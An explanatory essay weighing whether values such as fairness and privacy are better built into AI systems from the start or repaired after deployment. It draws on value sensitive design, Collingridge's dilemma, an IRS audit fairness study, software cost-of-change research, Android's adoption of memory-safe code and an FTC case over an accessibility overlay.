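# Building values into AI systems from the start or adding them after deployment: the arguments and the evidence

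## What the two approaches are and how they can be compared

People who build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have two ways to make a system respect values such as fairness, privacy and safety. They can design the system around those values from the start, or change it later, usually after somebody finds a fault. Many writers on AI ethics favour the first way and doubt that the second works at all. In *Ethics Is the Defining Issue for the Future of AI*, an article from the University of Virginia's business school, McCance (2026) writes, "Ethics cannot be bolted on later". McCance compares waiting to retrofitting seat belts in cars already on the road, and says that adding ethics late is slower, costlier and harder to enforce. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, calls adding restrictions after a failure "insufficient". Catapang (2026), in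 *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, argues that faults in the data pass into training and then into what users see, so late interventions, though necessary, are "inherently less effective".

These claims differ in strength. A single successful late repair would refute the claim that ethics literally cannot be added later. The weaker claim is that, for the same fault, a late repair takes longer, costs more or removes less of the harm than an early remedy. McCance's comparison supports only this weaker claim, since a garage can fit seat belts to an old car. Even the weaker claim is useful as advice only if the builders could have foreseen the fault and their early work survives into the finished system. Measurements are then needed to show whether the early remedy works better than the late one. McCance gives none, and Catapang leaves the testing of the proposed framework to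 a later evaluation, with success criteria fixed in advance.

### Value sensitive design

The best-known method for building values in from the start is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the mid-1990s. They use "value" to mean roughly anything that people consider important in their lives, with an emphasis on moral matters such as privacy or trust. Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* divides the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers repeat and combine.

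The conceptual investigation begins with the people the software will affect. Direct stakeholders are those who use the system or its output, here the recruiters. Indirect stakeholders are everyone else affected by its use, here especially the applicants, who may never learn that the software exists. Designers often overlook indirect stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers have often thought about hospitals, insurers and doctors but too little about patients. Because every human being could count as an indirect stakeholder in some designs, they suggest a rule of thumb, which is to put first the people the system affects strongly, and then large groups it affects somewhat. This still leaves much to the researcher's discretion. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) raises this concern, arguing that unchecked intuitions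 about who belongs in the design process have caused severe harm, often to communities that were already marginalised.

The designers then list benefits and harms for each group, name the values at stake and define each value precisely enough to build from. *VSD in Practice*, Northeastern University's guide to the method, shows how much the definition can affect the design. A platform that defines free expression as "no censorship" will moderate as little as possible, while one that defines it as as much communication as possible will remove the hate speech and bullying that drive other people away.

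Fairness in the CV tool can likewise be defined in more than one way. It could mean that the tool shortlists the same share of men and of women. Or it could mean equalized odds, which requires a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) to have the same true positive and false positive rates for each group. If the tool shortlists 80 per cent of qualified men and 10 per cent of unqualified men, equalized odds requires the same two figures for women. If half of the women who apply are qualified but only 30 per cent of the men are, the tool will then shortlist 45 per cent of the women and 31 per cent of the men. This satisfies equalized odds but not the equal-shares definition, so the designers have to choose between them.

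The empirical investigation checks this desk work by studying people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. For hiring, *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used posts from 2019 to 2023 on r/jobs, a large Reddit forum for job seekers. It collected 388,108 posts, kept the 216,441 that had not been deleted or removed, and analysed those that raised concerns about fairness. It found four themes: discrimination over personal attributes, including ones that the law does not protect; biased interactions; misread qualifications; and the imbalance of power between job seekers and employers. A definition of fairness that compares only men with women misses most of these concerns, and the firm would have to widen it.

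In the technical investigation, designers examine how an existing mechanism helps or hinders a value, or they build a new one. The firm might find that a model trained on its past hires favours the groups it used to hire, and remove words that reveal sex or age from the CVs. It can also change what recruiters see. He and colleagues propose hiding visual features that act as proxies for personal attributes. They also cite a finding that information about a candidate's own past performance reduces discrimination, while information about their group's performance can increase it.

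Machine learning makes this step harder because designers do not write out what the system will do; it learns patterns from data. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) describes one response, value-sensitive algorithm design, in which members of the community concerned guide critical decisions throughout training.

Values also conflict. To check its shortlists for bias, the firm needs to know applicants' sex or ethnicity, which reduces their privacy. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) collects fourteen techniques, including one for such conflicts called value dams and flows. Designers first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (projects have used a threshold of about 7 to 10 per cent), then favour the remaining options that many people like.

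An early trial of the whole method dealt with web cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise a browser. Friedman's team began with informed consent and broke it down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They judged five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria and found that the default setting was still to accept every cookie in 1999, as it had been in 1995. They then redesigned the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived. Evaluations along the way led them to add another criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent start to answer without thinking.

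The browser already existed, though, so this example of early design was also a repair of existing software. The method continues after launch. Friedman and colleagues warn that unanticipated values often emerge after deployment, and they advise designers to keep the architecture flexible. The last step in Northeastern University's procedure is to monitor the system and respond to change. Design teams may not carry out all these steps in practice.

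### The retrofit route

A retrofit is a change made for ethical reasons to a system that is already built or in use. It starts with a complaint or an audit, which is a structured check of the system against stated criteria, by its maker or by outsiders. For example, older applicants might complain about the CV tool. An auditor could then give it pairs of CVs that differ only in the year of graduation and find that it usually ranks the older candidate lower.

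The next step is to find the cause, which may lie in the record of past hires, in the model's use of graduation year as a stand-in for age, or in recruiters who read only the first page of results. Patching the wrong part will achieve little. The patch can be small, such as deleting the graduation year from every CV, or large; Catapang lists updating, retraining and even suspending a system. Finally, somebody has to run the paired comparison again on fresh CVs, check that the patch has not made the tool less accurate or unfair to another group, and repeat these tests later, since both applicants and jobs change.

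Developers who repair a system after deployment can work from a fault that people have observed, but those people have had to live with it in the meantime. Official advisers tend to recommend both approaches. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's November 2026 statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommend stronger testing for risky or hard-to-reverse deployments, along with continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from failures and near misses.

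### A scale from early to late

Someone can change a system at many points between the first idea for it and its shutdown. The table lists seven, with the CV tool as the example.

| Point of change | Example | Who can usually make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Check CVs for missing documents instead of ranking people | The firm that commissions the tool |
| Data | Remove words that reveal sex or age | The developer |
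| Training | Penalise the model for relying on those attributes | The developer |
| Outputs | Reorder the finished ranking | The developer, sometimes the employer |
| Interface | Hide photographs from recruiters | The developer or the employer |
| Rules of use | Have a person read every rejected CV | The employer or a regulator |
| Withdrawal | Stop using the tool | The employer, the developer or a court |

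Northeastern University uses the term "choice points" for the places where a design team can intervene. In its example, the makers of a fitness app need location data but can choose to keep it on the user's phone in aggregated form. Outsiders usually have fewer choice points. An employer who rents the CV tool cannot retrain it, but can overrule it or cancel the contract.

The table follows the order in which work passes through a system, which can differ from the order in which changes are made. A developer can retrain a model on corrected data, an early stage, years after launch, or adjust its outputs, a late stage, before anyone has used it. Writers who insist that ethics cannot wait are arguing about when to act. Experiments more often compare stages of the process, so their results do not automatically apply to that argument.

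Research on fair classifiers names methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing corrects the training data, for instance by replacing words that name a sensitive attribute. In-processing changes the training procedure, such as by adding a penalty that discourages the model from encoding the attribute. Post-processing corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. He et al. give DetGreedy as a typical example of post-processing. This algorithm fills a ranking with the most relevant candidates available while keeping the number from each group between a minimum and a maximum.

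Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected documents. Post-training uses example dialogues and feedback to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often by someone other than its maker, and it can happen long after release. Pretraining, midtraining and the first round of post-training normally all happen before public use, so an experiment that finds one of them better than another compares two kinds of training done before deployment.

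### Values intended, embodied and realised

Suppose the firm adopts fairness as a goal and its shortlists still come out skewed. The fault may lie with the design or with the recruiters. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes intended values, which designers aim at, from realised values, which actual use brings about. A system *embodies* a value if its designers designed it for that value and, as a result, using it properly promotes the value. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its designers intended it to. A bread knife does not embody killing, although someone can kill with it.

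Unintended effects are harder to classify. A recommender system may steadily push people into echo chambers without anyone having intended it. On this definition the system embodies no bad value, which seems too lenient. Dropping the reference to intentions would avoid this result, but Van de Poel resists that because the bread knife would then embody killing. He argues instead that once a harm occurs systematically, the designers become obliged to redesign the system, and that the recommender fails to embody positive values it ought to have.

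The distinction also helps a firm identify what went wrong. If the CV tool ranks people fairly but recruiters skip the foreign names, the firm can leave the software alone and change how people use it. If the ranking is skewed, changing how people use the tool will not be enough. And if nobody had thought about disabled applicants, the firm has to add to the values it intends the tool to serve before it redesigns anything.

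This account gives no reason to prefer building values in from the start over adding them later. Redesign can embed a value that the first design lacked, and it may require changing only some components, such as the rules people follow when working with the software. Values built in at the start may also not last, since a system that keeps adapting may stop promoting them.

### What "works" can mean

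Comparing the two approaches starts with whether each reduces harm, but studies mostly measure a substitute. For a classifier, this may be the gap between two groups' error rates. For a language model, it is often the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. Northeastern University separates technical measures of success, such as predictive accuracy or clicks, from technological ones, which concern the effect on people, society and the environment. A technical measure such as time spent on a website can be high because users like the site or because they are lost.

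The effort and losses involved in each approach are easier to count, but also easier to miscount. Counting only programmers' hours leaves out what rejected applicants lost before the repair, and counting only repairs leaves out the effort that careful designers spend on problems that would never have arisen. The comparison also depends on whether the effect lasts. A correction can wear off when the developer updates the model, when its users change, or when someone else fine-tunes it.

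Legitimacy is a separate question of who decided which values the system should serve, and whether the people it affects had a say and can contest the result. Good outcomes do not guarantee legitimacy. He and colleagues, for example, cite research in which job applicants judged algorithmic hiring less fair even when the decision was in their favor. A tool may also rank people badly even if every stakeholder group was consulted and approved it.

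An ideal comparison of early and late work would keep the fault, the starting system and the measure the same, and vary only the point or the date of the change. Laboratory experiments can come close to this, mostly when they measure harm and sometimes when they measure lasting effect. Case histories of deployed systems can't, because nobody builds the same hiring tool twice to compare the results. Even so, most of the evidence on cost and legitimacy has to come from case histories.

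## Why early design should win, and why it might not

The best-known account of the choice between early and late control is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. People seldom have both, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, they can change it easily but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

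*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are plain, but the car is hard to change because so many other technologies depend on it, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

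History shows that technologies can be controlled, although the dilemma, taken literally, makes control impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up, and fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined for decades. New technologies often carry familiar risks. For example, a new engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Engineers can also build layers of precaution into aircraft and power stations. Control has been harder where the cause of harm was newly discovered, where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability. By that standard, discrimination by a CV-ranking tool is a familiar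 risk in a new product, while a general-purpose chatbot is closer to the hard cases. The article counts late control as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010) note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This matters for software that a developer may retrain every few months.

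### The case for designing early

Entrenchment can happen inside a single system. The outcome a model learns to predict affects which data the developer collects, how the developer tests the model and what users see, so changing that outcome can mean redoing all the rest. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months with the data scientists of a company they call CarCorp, which sent dealers the details of people seeking car loans and wanted to send better leads. The team came to define a better lead as someone a dealer would finance. It tried to predict this from dealers' past decisions but had too little data on those decisions, so it settled for predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500. People with lower scores might then never reach a dealer, even one who had lent to such people before. The team did not explicitly debate the ethics of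 these choices.

Passi and Barocas quote a warning that teams make many such decisions early and quickly and rarely examine them critically again. Yet CarCorp's team changed its target partway through because it lacked data, and the company halted the project when the model did little better than chance on scores near 500. A fairness review in the first week would have examined a target that the team later dropped. If late changes are hard because parts depend on each other, a repair should take more work when more parts rely on the faulty one, and a fault in an isolated part should take about the same work to fix at any time.

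Advocates of early design also argue that nobody can correct a badly chosen target by adjusting a model's output. US tax audits provide a good test. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used classification models since the 1970s to help choose which returns to audit. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) trained models on about 71,900 returns that the IRS had audited at random. People with higher incomes were more likely to underpay, and the highest earners underpaid by the largest amounts, but the IRS was auditing many people on low incomes at least as often as the highest earners. The researchers used each model to select 0.644 per cent of taxpayers, the IRS's average audit rate.

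They began with a random forest, a flexible type of classifier, and trained it to predict whether a return understated the tax owed by more than $200. It was wrong about only 3.5 per cent of the returns it picked. But it picked nobody from the richest fifth of taxpayers, and its audits would have raised just over $3 billion a year. The researchers then tried three remedies:

- Imposing standard fairness constraints during training moved some audits up the income scale, but cut revenue to as little as $600 million.
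- Adjusting the final selection so that audit rates could not fall as income rose cost only about $50 million in revenue.
- Training the model to predict the amount of underpaid tax, instead of whether there was any, raised revenue to about $10 billion and moved audits strongly towards high incomes.

The output correction repaired the pattern of audits, at least by the researchers' minimal standard, and cost far less than the constraints in training. But it could not recover the missing revenue, because this kind of adjustment uses only the model's score and the person's income group. If two people in the same group have the same score, it can't tell a $300 error from a $300,000 one.

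*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) proposes a more sophisticated correction with the same limit. In its example, a school wants to know which pupils would fail without a tutor, but its records show only who failed, and some pupils passed because they had a tutor. The method estimates the outcome without tutoring, then randomly changes some of the existing tool's yes-or-no answers, with probabilities that depend only on the pupil's group and the original answer. This moves the tool towards a target it was never trained on. Output corrections can therefore sometimes deal with a wrong target, but they cannot supply information that the original model failed to extract.

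In the tax study, choosing the better target would not have been enough without the money to act on it. An audit of someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million instead of fixing the number of audits, selecting by predicted amount alone raised $2.2 billion, while the original classifier raised $3.7 billion. Selecting for the best return per dollar sent nearly all the audits to people on lower incomes, whichever model they used.

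Developers can look for a bad target before they build anything. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends checking whether a proposed target predicts other outcomes it ought to be related to. For example, the makers of a CV-screening tool could check whether the applicants recruiters shortlisted in the past did well in the job. They could run the same check after launch, but by then the tool would already have been rejecting people.

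Removing something a model has learned is also harder than deleting a rule from ordinary software. Training spreads what the model learns over a very large number of weights, and developers often do not know which ones to change. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that fixing ethical faults after training and deployment is "often infeasible or even impossible in practice", and warns that some attempts to remove bias may amplify it. The paper itself studies how teams choose between ideas for AI products and does not measure late repair. A direct test would compare a model that never learned a harmful behaviour with one that learned it and then went through corrective training. If the corrected model does as well on new cases, and still does after further fine-tuning of both models, this argument for early design fails for that behaviour.

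The remaining argument is about money and power. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to come immediately and go to particular people or firms, while the harms come later and fall on the public. By the time the harms are visible, the technology has defenders. Genus and Stirling list other obstacles Collingridge identified, including competition that narrows the options people consider, experts who shield their favoured technology from criticism, and scale. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, which all took a long time to build and tied up a lot of capital. Retraining a large language model from scratch has some of these features, though reordering a CV tool's shortlist has none of them.

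If resistance of this kind matters, firms should be slower to make repairs that cost them revenue than repairs that are just as difficult technically but don't. Finding no such difference would count against the argument. Launch can also create pressure for change, since people who have been harmed can complain, while those who might be harmed later usually don't. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that in environmental regulation, advocates of control often lose the first dispute or two, but their chances improve with time.

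### The case for repairing late

Nobody can design against a harm they have not thought of. Jung and colleagues favour early work but accept that harms are hard to anticipate, because the same AI system may end up in very different social settings. Some technologies are easier to forecast than others, however. Croy points out that people could forecast the consequences of the electric car in 1990 much better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908. Researchers could test foresight about AI by giving experts the original design documents for a set of products from some years ago. The experts, who must not know what happened next, would list the likely harms. Researchers would then compare the lists with the record, also counting the predicted harms that never happened. If the experts name most of the serious harms, the argument that harms cannot be foreseen is weak.

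Even a design team with perfect foresight about harms might find that people later judge the system by different values. Ibo van de Poel's *Design for value change* (2018) observed that work on value sensitive design had paid little attention to how values change while people adopt and use a system. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, distinguish five kinds of change:

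| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability, as environmental problems grew in the twentieth century |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, once studies linked wind turbine noise to problems among people living nearby |
| The priority of values shifts | Car makers pay more attention to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, not only of people in the car |
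| The meaning of a value shifts | People now think of privacy mainly as control over data, and less as having a room of one's own |
| The requirements that express a value change | The European Union outlawed battery cages for hens |

Some of these changes look more like new information than new values. People cared about health before there were wind turbines, and they later learned that turbine noise could affect it. The distinction matters little in practice to an engineer who has to alter a turbine, but it affects how much careful early research could have helped.

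Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend monitoring and redesign throughout a product's life and, like Friedman's team, products that are easy to modify. They also suggest products that people can use in several ways, or that remain good enough under several sets of values even if they are not the best under any one. Designers have to make these provisions at the start, so value change is as much a reason to make later repair easier through early work as it is to repair later. Value change matters most for systems that stay in use for a long time. To measure its importance, researchers could sort retrofits by whether the original designers already held the value behind the change. If most retrofits deal with discrimination, privacy breaches or other faults that the designers would have condemned, value change explains relatively few of them.

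Many organisations have no early design stage in which to build in values. Mishler and colleagues note that companies sell many widely used risk assessment tools as closed products, which the courts, hospitals and agencies that use them cannot alter internally. These users can still correct the output, which requires only the tool's answer and the person's group. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, add that some systems have no clear beginning. Software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse grew out of simpler record-keeping systems, so there was no initial stage at which to set out its values. This argument shows that late repair is sometimes the only option, but it doesn't show that late repair works well. The argument would be much weaker if buyers could routinely get suppliers to retrain a faulty model, or could check the model before signing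 the contract and choose another supplier.

Early design may also build in the values of the people who take part in it. Pozzi and Tacq argue that people with little influence are less likely to be invited to the early stages and more likely to suffer injustice. They describe Turkopticon, a tool that two researchers made for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. It added workers' reviews to the site's pages to help others decide whether to accept a task. This gave workers information that the platform had not provided, and they helped shape the tool. However, late repair is also biased, because it tends to serve people whose complaints attract attention. To test the objection to early design, researchers could compare the concerns that designers wrote down before launch with the complaints of groups they had not consulted. A close match would refute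 the objection. A mismatch that persisted even where designers had consulted those groups would point to a failure of foresight rather than exclusion.

Collingridge himself advised people to favor decisions that are easy to correct, not to wait for harms to appear. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it, both at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma often neglect his remedies, such as keeping several options open and avoiding large fixed costs when the cost of a later correction is unknown.

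### When an early measure pays

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a firm developing a CV tool can pay *e* for an early measure against a particular harm. Without the measure, the harm has probability *p*. The measure has probability *q* of preventing a harm that would otherwise occur. If the harm occurs, it does damage worth *h* before anyone repairs the tool, and the repair costs *l*.

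Without the early measure, the expected loss is *p*(*l* + *h*). With it, somebody pays *e* for certain and the expected loss from the harm falls to (1 − *q*)*p*(*l* + *h*). The measure therefore pays if

*e* < *q* · *p* · (*l* + *h*).

In an invented example, the early measure costs $100,000 and the harm has a 20 per cent chance of occurring. The late repair would cost $500,000 and the damage before it $1,500,000, so *l* + *h* is $2,000,000. If the measure works half the time (*q* = 0.5), it saves 0.5 × 0.2 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 on average, which is twice its cost. If it works only one time in five, it saves $80,000, which is less than its cost. It breaks even at *q* = 0.25. In both cases, waiting costs twenty times as much as the early measure if the harm occurs, so showing that late repairs are expensive is not enough to show that early measures are worth the money.

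The result also depends on whose costs are counted. Rejected applicants bear most of *h*, so a firm that considers only its own costs may leave it out. If the firm counts only *l*, even an early measure that always worked would save just 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000, which is exactly what the measure costs. The firm could therefore decide to wait without miscalculating, even though the measure would be well worth its cost for everyone taken together. Liability for *h* would change the firm's answer.

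Poor foresight also lowers the return on early design. Suppose the firm still expects a 20 per cent chance of trouble, but it could come from any of ten equally likely and mutually exclusive faults, each needing its own $100,000 measure. Each measure then guards against a 2 per cent risk and, if it works half the time, saves only $20,000 on average. The firm would do better to spend on finding and fixing whichever fault turns up. Monitoring that costs $50,000 and cuts the damage from any of the faults by $500,000 would save $100,000 on average.

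Croy raises an objection that applies to this whole approach. Flexibility and monitoring cost money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on them without some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. If prediction really is impossible, nobody can make that judgement. But a rough estimate may be enough. With *q* at 0.5 and a single known fault, the firm needs to know only whether *p* is above or below 10 per cent. When knowledge is scarce, Croy suggests pursuing several lines of development and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

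The formula also assumes that the late repair works completely. Any damage it leaves behind belongs in the brackets with *l* and *h*, and may be the largest term if the harm can't be undone.

### Timing and depth

It is hard to measure *q* fairly, or to compare it with the success of late repairs, because early interventions also tend to be deeper than late ones. A team that starts early may reconsider the problem or collect better data, while a team that starts after a scandal may only have time to patch the output. If the early team gets better results, the cause could be depth, timing or both.

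The tax study shows how easily the two become confused. Choosing a target is normally one of the first steps in building a model, so its results may look like a victory for early design. But Black and colleagues tried all their remedies on the same old returns, and the IRS could switch to predicting amounts decades after adopting its first model. Their remedies could have come at either time:

| | Before the model is in use | After the model is in use |
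|---|---|---|
| Shallow change | Set audit rates that cannot fall as income rises | Add the same rule to the existing selection |
| Deep change | Train the first model to predict amounts | Retrain the existing model to predict amounts |

The study compares the rows of this table but provides no evidence about the columns. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which covers applying fairness methods to production systems, argues for the approach in the bottom right-hand cell. It treats measured unfairness as a symptom of an underlying problem, such as a wrong target, missing data or badly measured inputs, and advises developers to find and fix that problem instead of adjusting the optimisation.

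Differences in funding can similarly distort comparisons between early and late work. Firms that pay for ethical work at the start may also have more experienced engineers and longer schedules, so their systems might cause less harm whatever the ethicists did. Late repairs appear in the record only when something has gone wrong, so they include the difficult cases, whereas a harm that early work prevented usually leaves no trace.

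A repair may be shallow because it comes late, so an experiment that varied only the date of a change would miss part of the case for early design. An employer that has rented a finished CV tool cannot choose a new target for it, and a developer whose customers rely on the old rankings may be afraid to. Only the histories of deployed systems can show how often delay rules out a deeper repair.

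## Does fixing software late cost more?

The claim that addressing ethics early is cheaper resembles an older claim about ordinary software faults. Since the 1970s, many software engineers have believed that a mistake costs more to fix the longer it stays in a project, because later work builds on it. For example, one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code and their tests.

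### The cost-of-change curve

The American software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that software faults cost more to fix the later they are found. In his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, he plotted this increase using data on large systems from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before delivery on large projects, but much less on small ones. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) cites a 1988 estimate by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that requirements faults cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once they reach users.

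The best-known version of this claim comes from Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001). They wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" to an earlier version of the rule partly because the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. Good architecture could also lower the ratio considerably in large critical systems by confining most fixes to small, separate modules. This suggests that the cost of a fix depends more on how many other parts have come to rely on the fault than on the fault's age.

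The curve has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the citations and found that nearly all led to Boehm's book or related work. They identified nine sources that reported the effect from real projects, but other researchers can no longer check most of the underlying data. The reports also disagree about the size of the effect. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM gave ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 for large projects, while at NASA's Johnson Space Center certain noncritical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

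### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web shops and medical devices. Most were small, with a median of about six people working for two months. All used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers time their work and log where each fault arose and where they removed it. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the method.

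The researchers divided the time spent on each review, inspection or test by the number of faults it removed. The result includes the time spent finding a fault, fixing it and checking the fix. A long test that finds few faults can therefore have a high time per fault, which should favour the traditional curve. The table gives the median minutes per fault for three of the five stages at which faults arose.

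| Where the fault arose | First review | Testing single units | Testing combined units | Testing the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The only statistically significant increase was for faults from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. Unusually slow fixes did not follow the old curve either. For requirements faults, the slowest tenth of fixes took more than 42 minutes in the first review and more than 126 minutes in system testing.

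These results rule out a hundredfold rise during development in similar projects. They are weaker evidence against a doubling or tripling, because fix times varied so much that the statistical test could have failed to detect a real rise of that size.

Menzies and colleagues offer five possible explanations, which they have not tested. The effect may be a relic of the punch-card era, it may occur only intermittently, or it may be confined to very large systems. Modern working methods may encourage people to revise old code, and modern tools may make that easier. The punch-card explanation and the last two imply that engineers can keep late fixes from costing more, and careful early work may be one way they do so. The teams in the study planned closely, reviewed their own work against checklists, inspected each other's work, and removed 44 per cent of faults before coding. The study therefore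 doesn't show that a team could skip the early checks without raising its costs.

The records also stop at delivery. The researchers reply that earlier studies reported steep rises in cost well before that point, so the effect should have been visible here. That is a fair argument against the traditional curve, but the records don't show what fixes cost once customers depend on a product. They also don't cover retraining a machine-learning model, where computing and new data may cost more than developers' time.

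This evidence has a larger gap when the faults are ethical. It counts the minutes developers spend on the repair, which is one term in the previous section's decision rule, but omits the damage done before the repair.

Boehm and Basili's own figures show how much can depend on the damage. Highly dependable software costs about 50 per cent more to develop, per instruction, than the least dependable kind. Maintaining the cheap kind costs about 50 per cent more than developing it did, and maintaining the dependable kind about 15 per cent less. Suppose that development gets 30 per cent of the weight and maintenance 70 per cent, a split they call typical. With the development cost of cheap software set at 1, the totals are:

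- Cheap software: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35
- Dependable software: 1.5 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 1.34

Building carefully therefore roughly breaks even on engineering costs alone, and its advantage comes from avoiding the harm that faults do once the software is in use. For a system such as commercial billing, Boehm and Basili estimate that low dependability makes the total cost of ownership about three times as high, through lost sales, lawsuits, extra customer service and customers who don't return. The owner bears all of these costs, whereas most of the damage from an unfair CV tool falls on applicants.

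### Memory safety in Android

Google's Android team has long built memory safety into new code while leaving most old code in place. A program with a memory-safety flaw can read or write parts of a device's memory that it shouldn't, and attackers can often use the flaw to take control of the program. Programmers using C and C++ have to avoid such flaws themselves, while Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of them automatically. Google (2022) explained that the team aimed to write new code in these safer languages, not to convert the existing C and C++.

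| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | Fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% |

The counts for 2019 and 2022 come from Google's 2022 post, and the 2024 count comes from The Hacker News (2025). Google (2024) reported the fall from 76 to 24 per cent. The latest figure, from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (November 2025), is based on nearly a full year of data.

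The total could fall without a rewrite of the old code because developers keep finding and fixing its flaws, and the safer languages add few new ones. Arghire, in SecurityWeek, quotes Google's summary: "once we turn off the tap of new vulnerabilities, they decrease exponentially".

Google warned in 2022 that correlation does not prove causation. It had also added late protections, including automated testing and a memory allocator that makes some flaws harder to exploit. It judged that these could not explain the whole change, since other projects using the same tools had seen no similar shift. Total reported vulnerabilities stayed at around 20 a month from 2019 to 2022, so other kinds must have increased as memory-safety flaws fell. These other kinds were mostly less dangerous. In 2022 memory-safety flaws made up 36 per cent of all reported vulnerabilities but 86 per cent of those rated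 critical.

Writing in Rust also saved work. According to Vander Stoep, Rust changes spend about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and developers undo medium and large ones only about a quarter as often. The team had found one potential memory-safety flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in C and C++. People have had longer to search the older code, which exaggerates the difference, but not by nearly enough to explain it. The team caught the Rust flaw before public release, and the hardened allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

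This was early for each new component, which was memory-safe from its first line, but late for Android as a whole, which had been in use for years before the team turned to Rust. A firm that neglected a value at first can therefore still benefit from including it from the start in what it builds next.

The strategy would be harder to apply to a CV tool. Programming tools can enforce most of memory safety line by line, but fairness depends on the data, the applicants and the recruiters. New Android components can run alongside old ones, whereas a model retrained on a firm's old hiring decisions keeps learning from them, so retraining can keep introducing the same flaws. Security flaws, like unfair hiring decisions, mostly harm people outside the company, but Google hears about many of them because it rewards researchers who report them, and those researchers can demonstrate what they have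 found. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and can rarely tell whether it was part of a pattern.

### Accessibility overlays

Accessibility is itself an ethical matter, since a badly built website shuts out people with disabilities. The usual standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), requires, for example, that people can operate a site without a mouse and that images have text descriptions for screen readers, programs that read pages aloud to blind users. An accessibility overlay is a script that a site's owner adds to a finished site to adjust what the visitor's browser shows without changing the site's own code.

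AccessiBe sold an overlay called accessWidget, which cost most customers $490 a year. The company advertised that one line of code would make a site meet 30 per cent of the WCAG requirements at once, and that AI would handle the other 70 per cent within 48 hours. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement over these claims and over paid reviews that looked independent. The final order, which the FTC approved that April, required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website compliant or keep it compliant.

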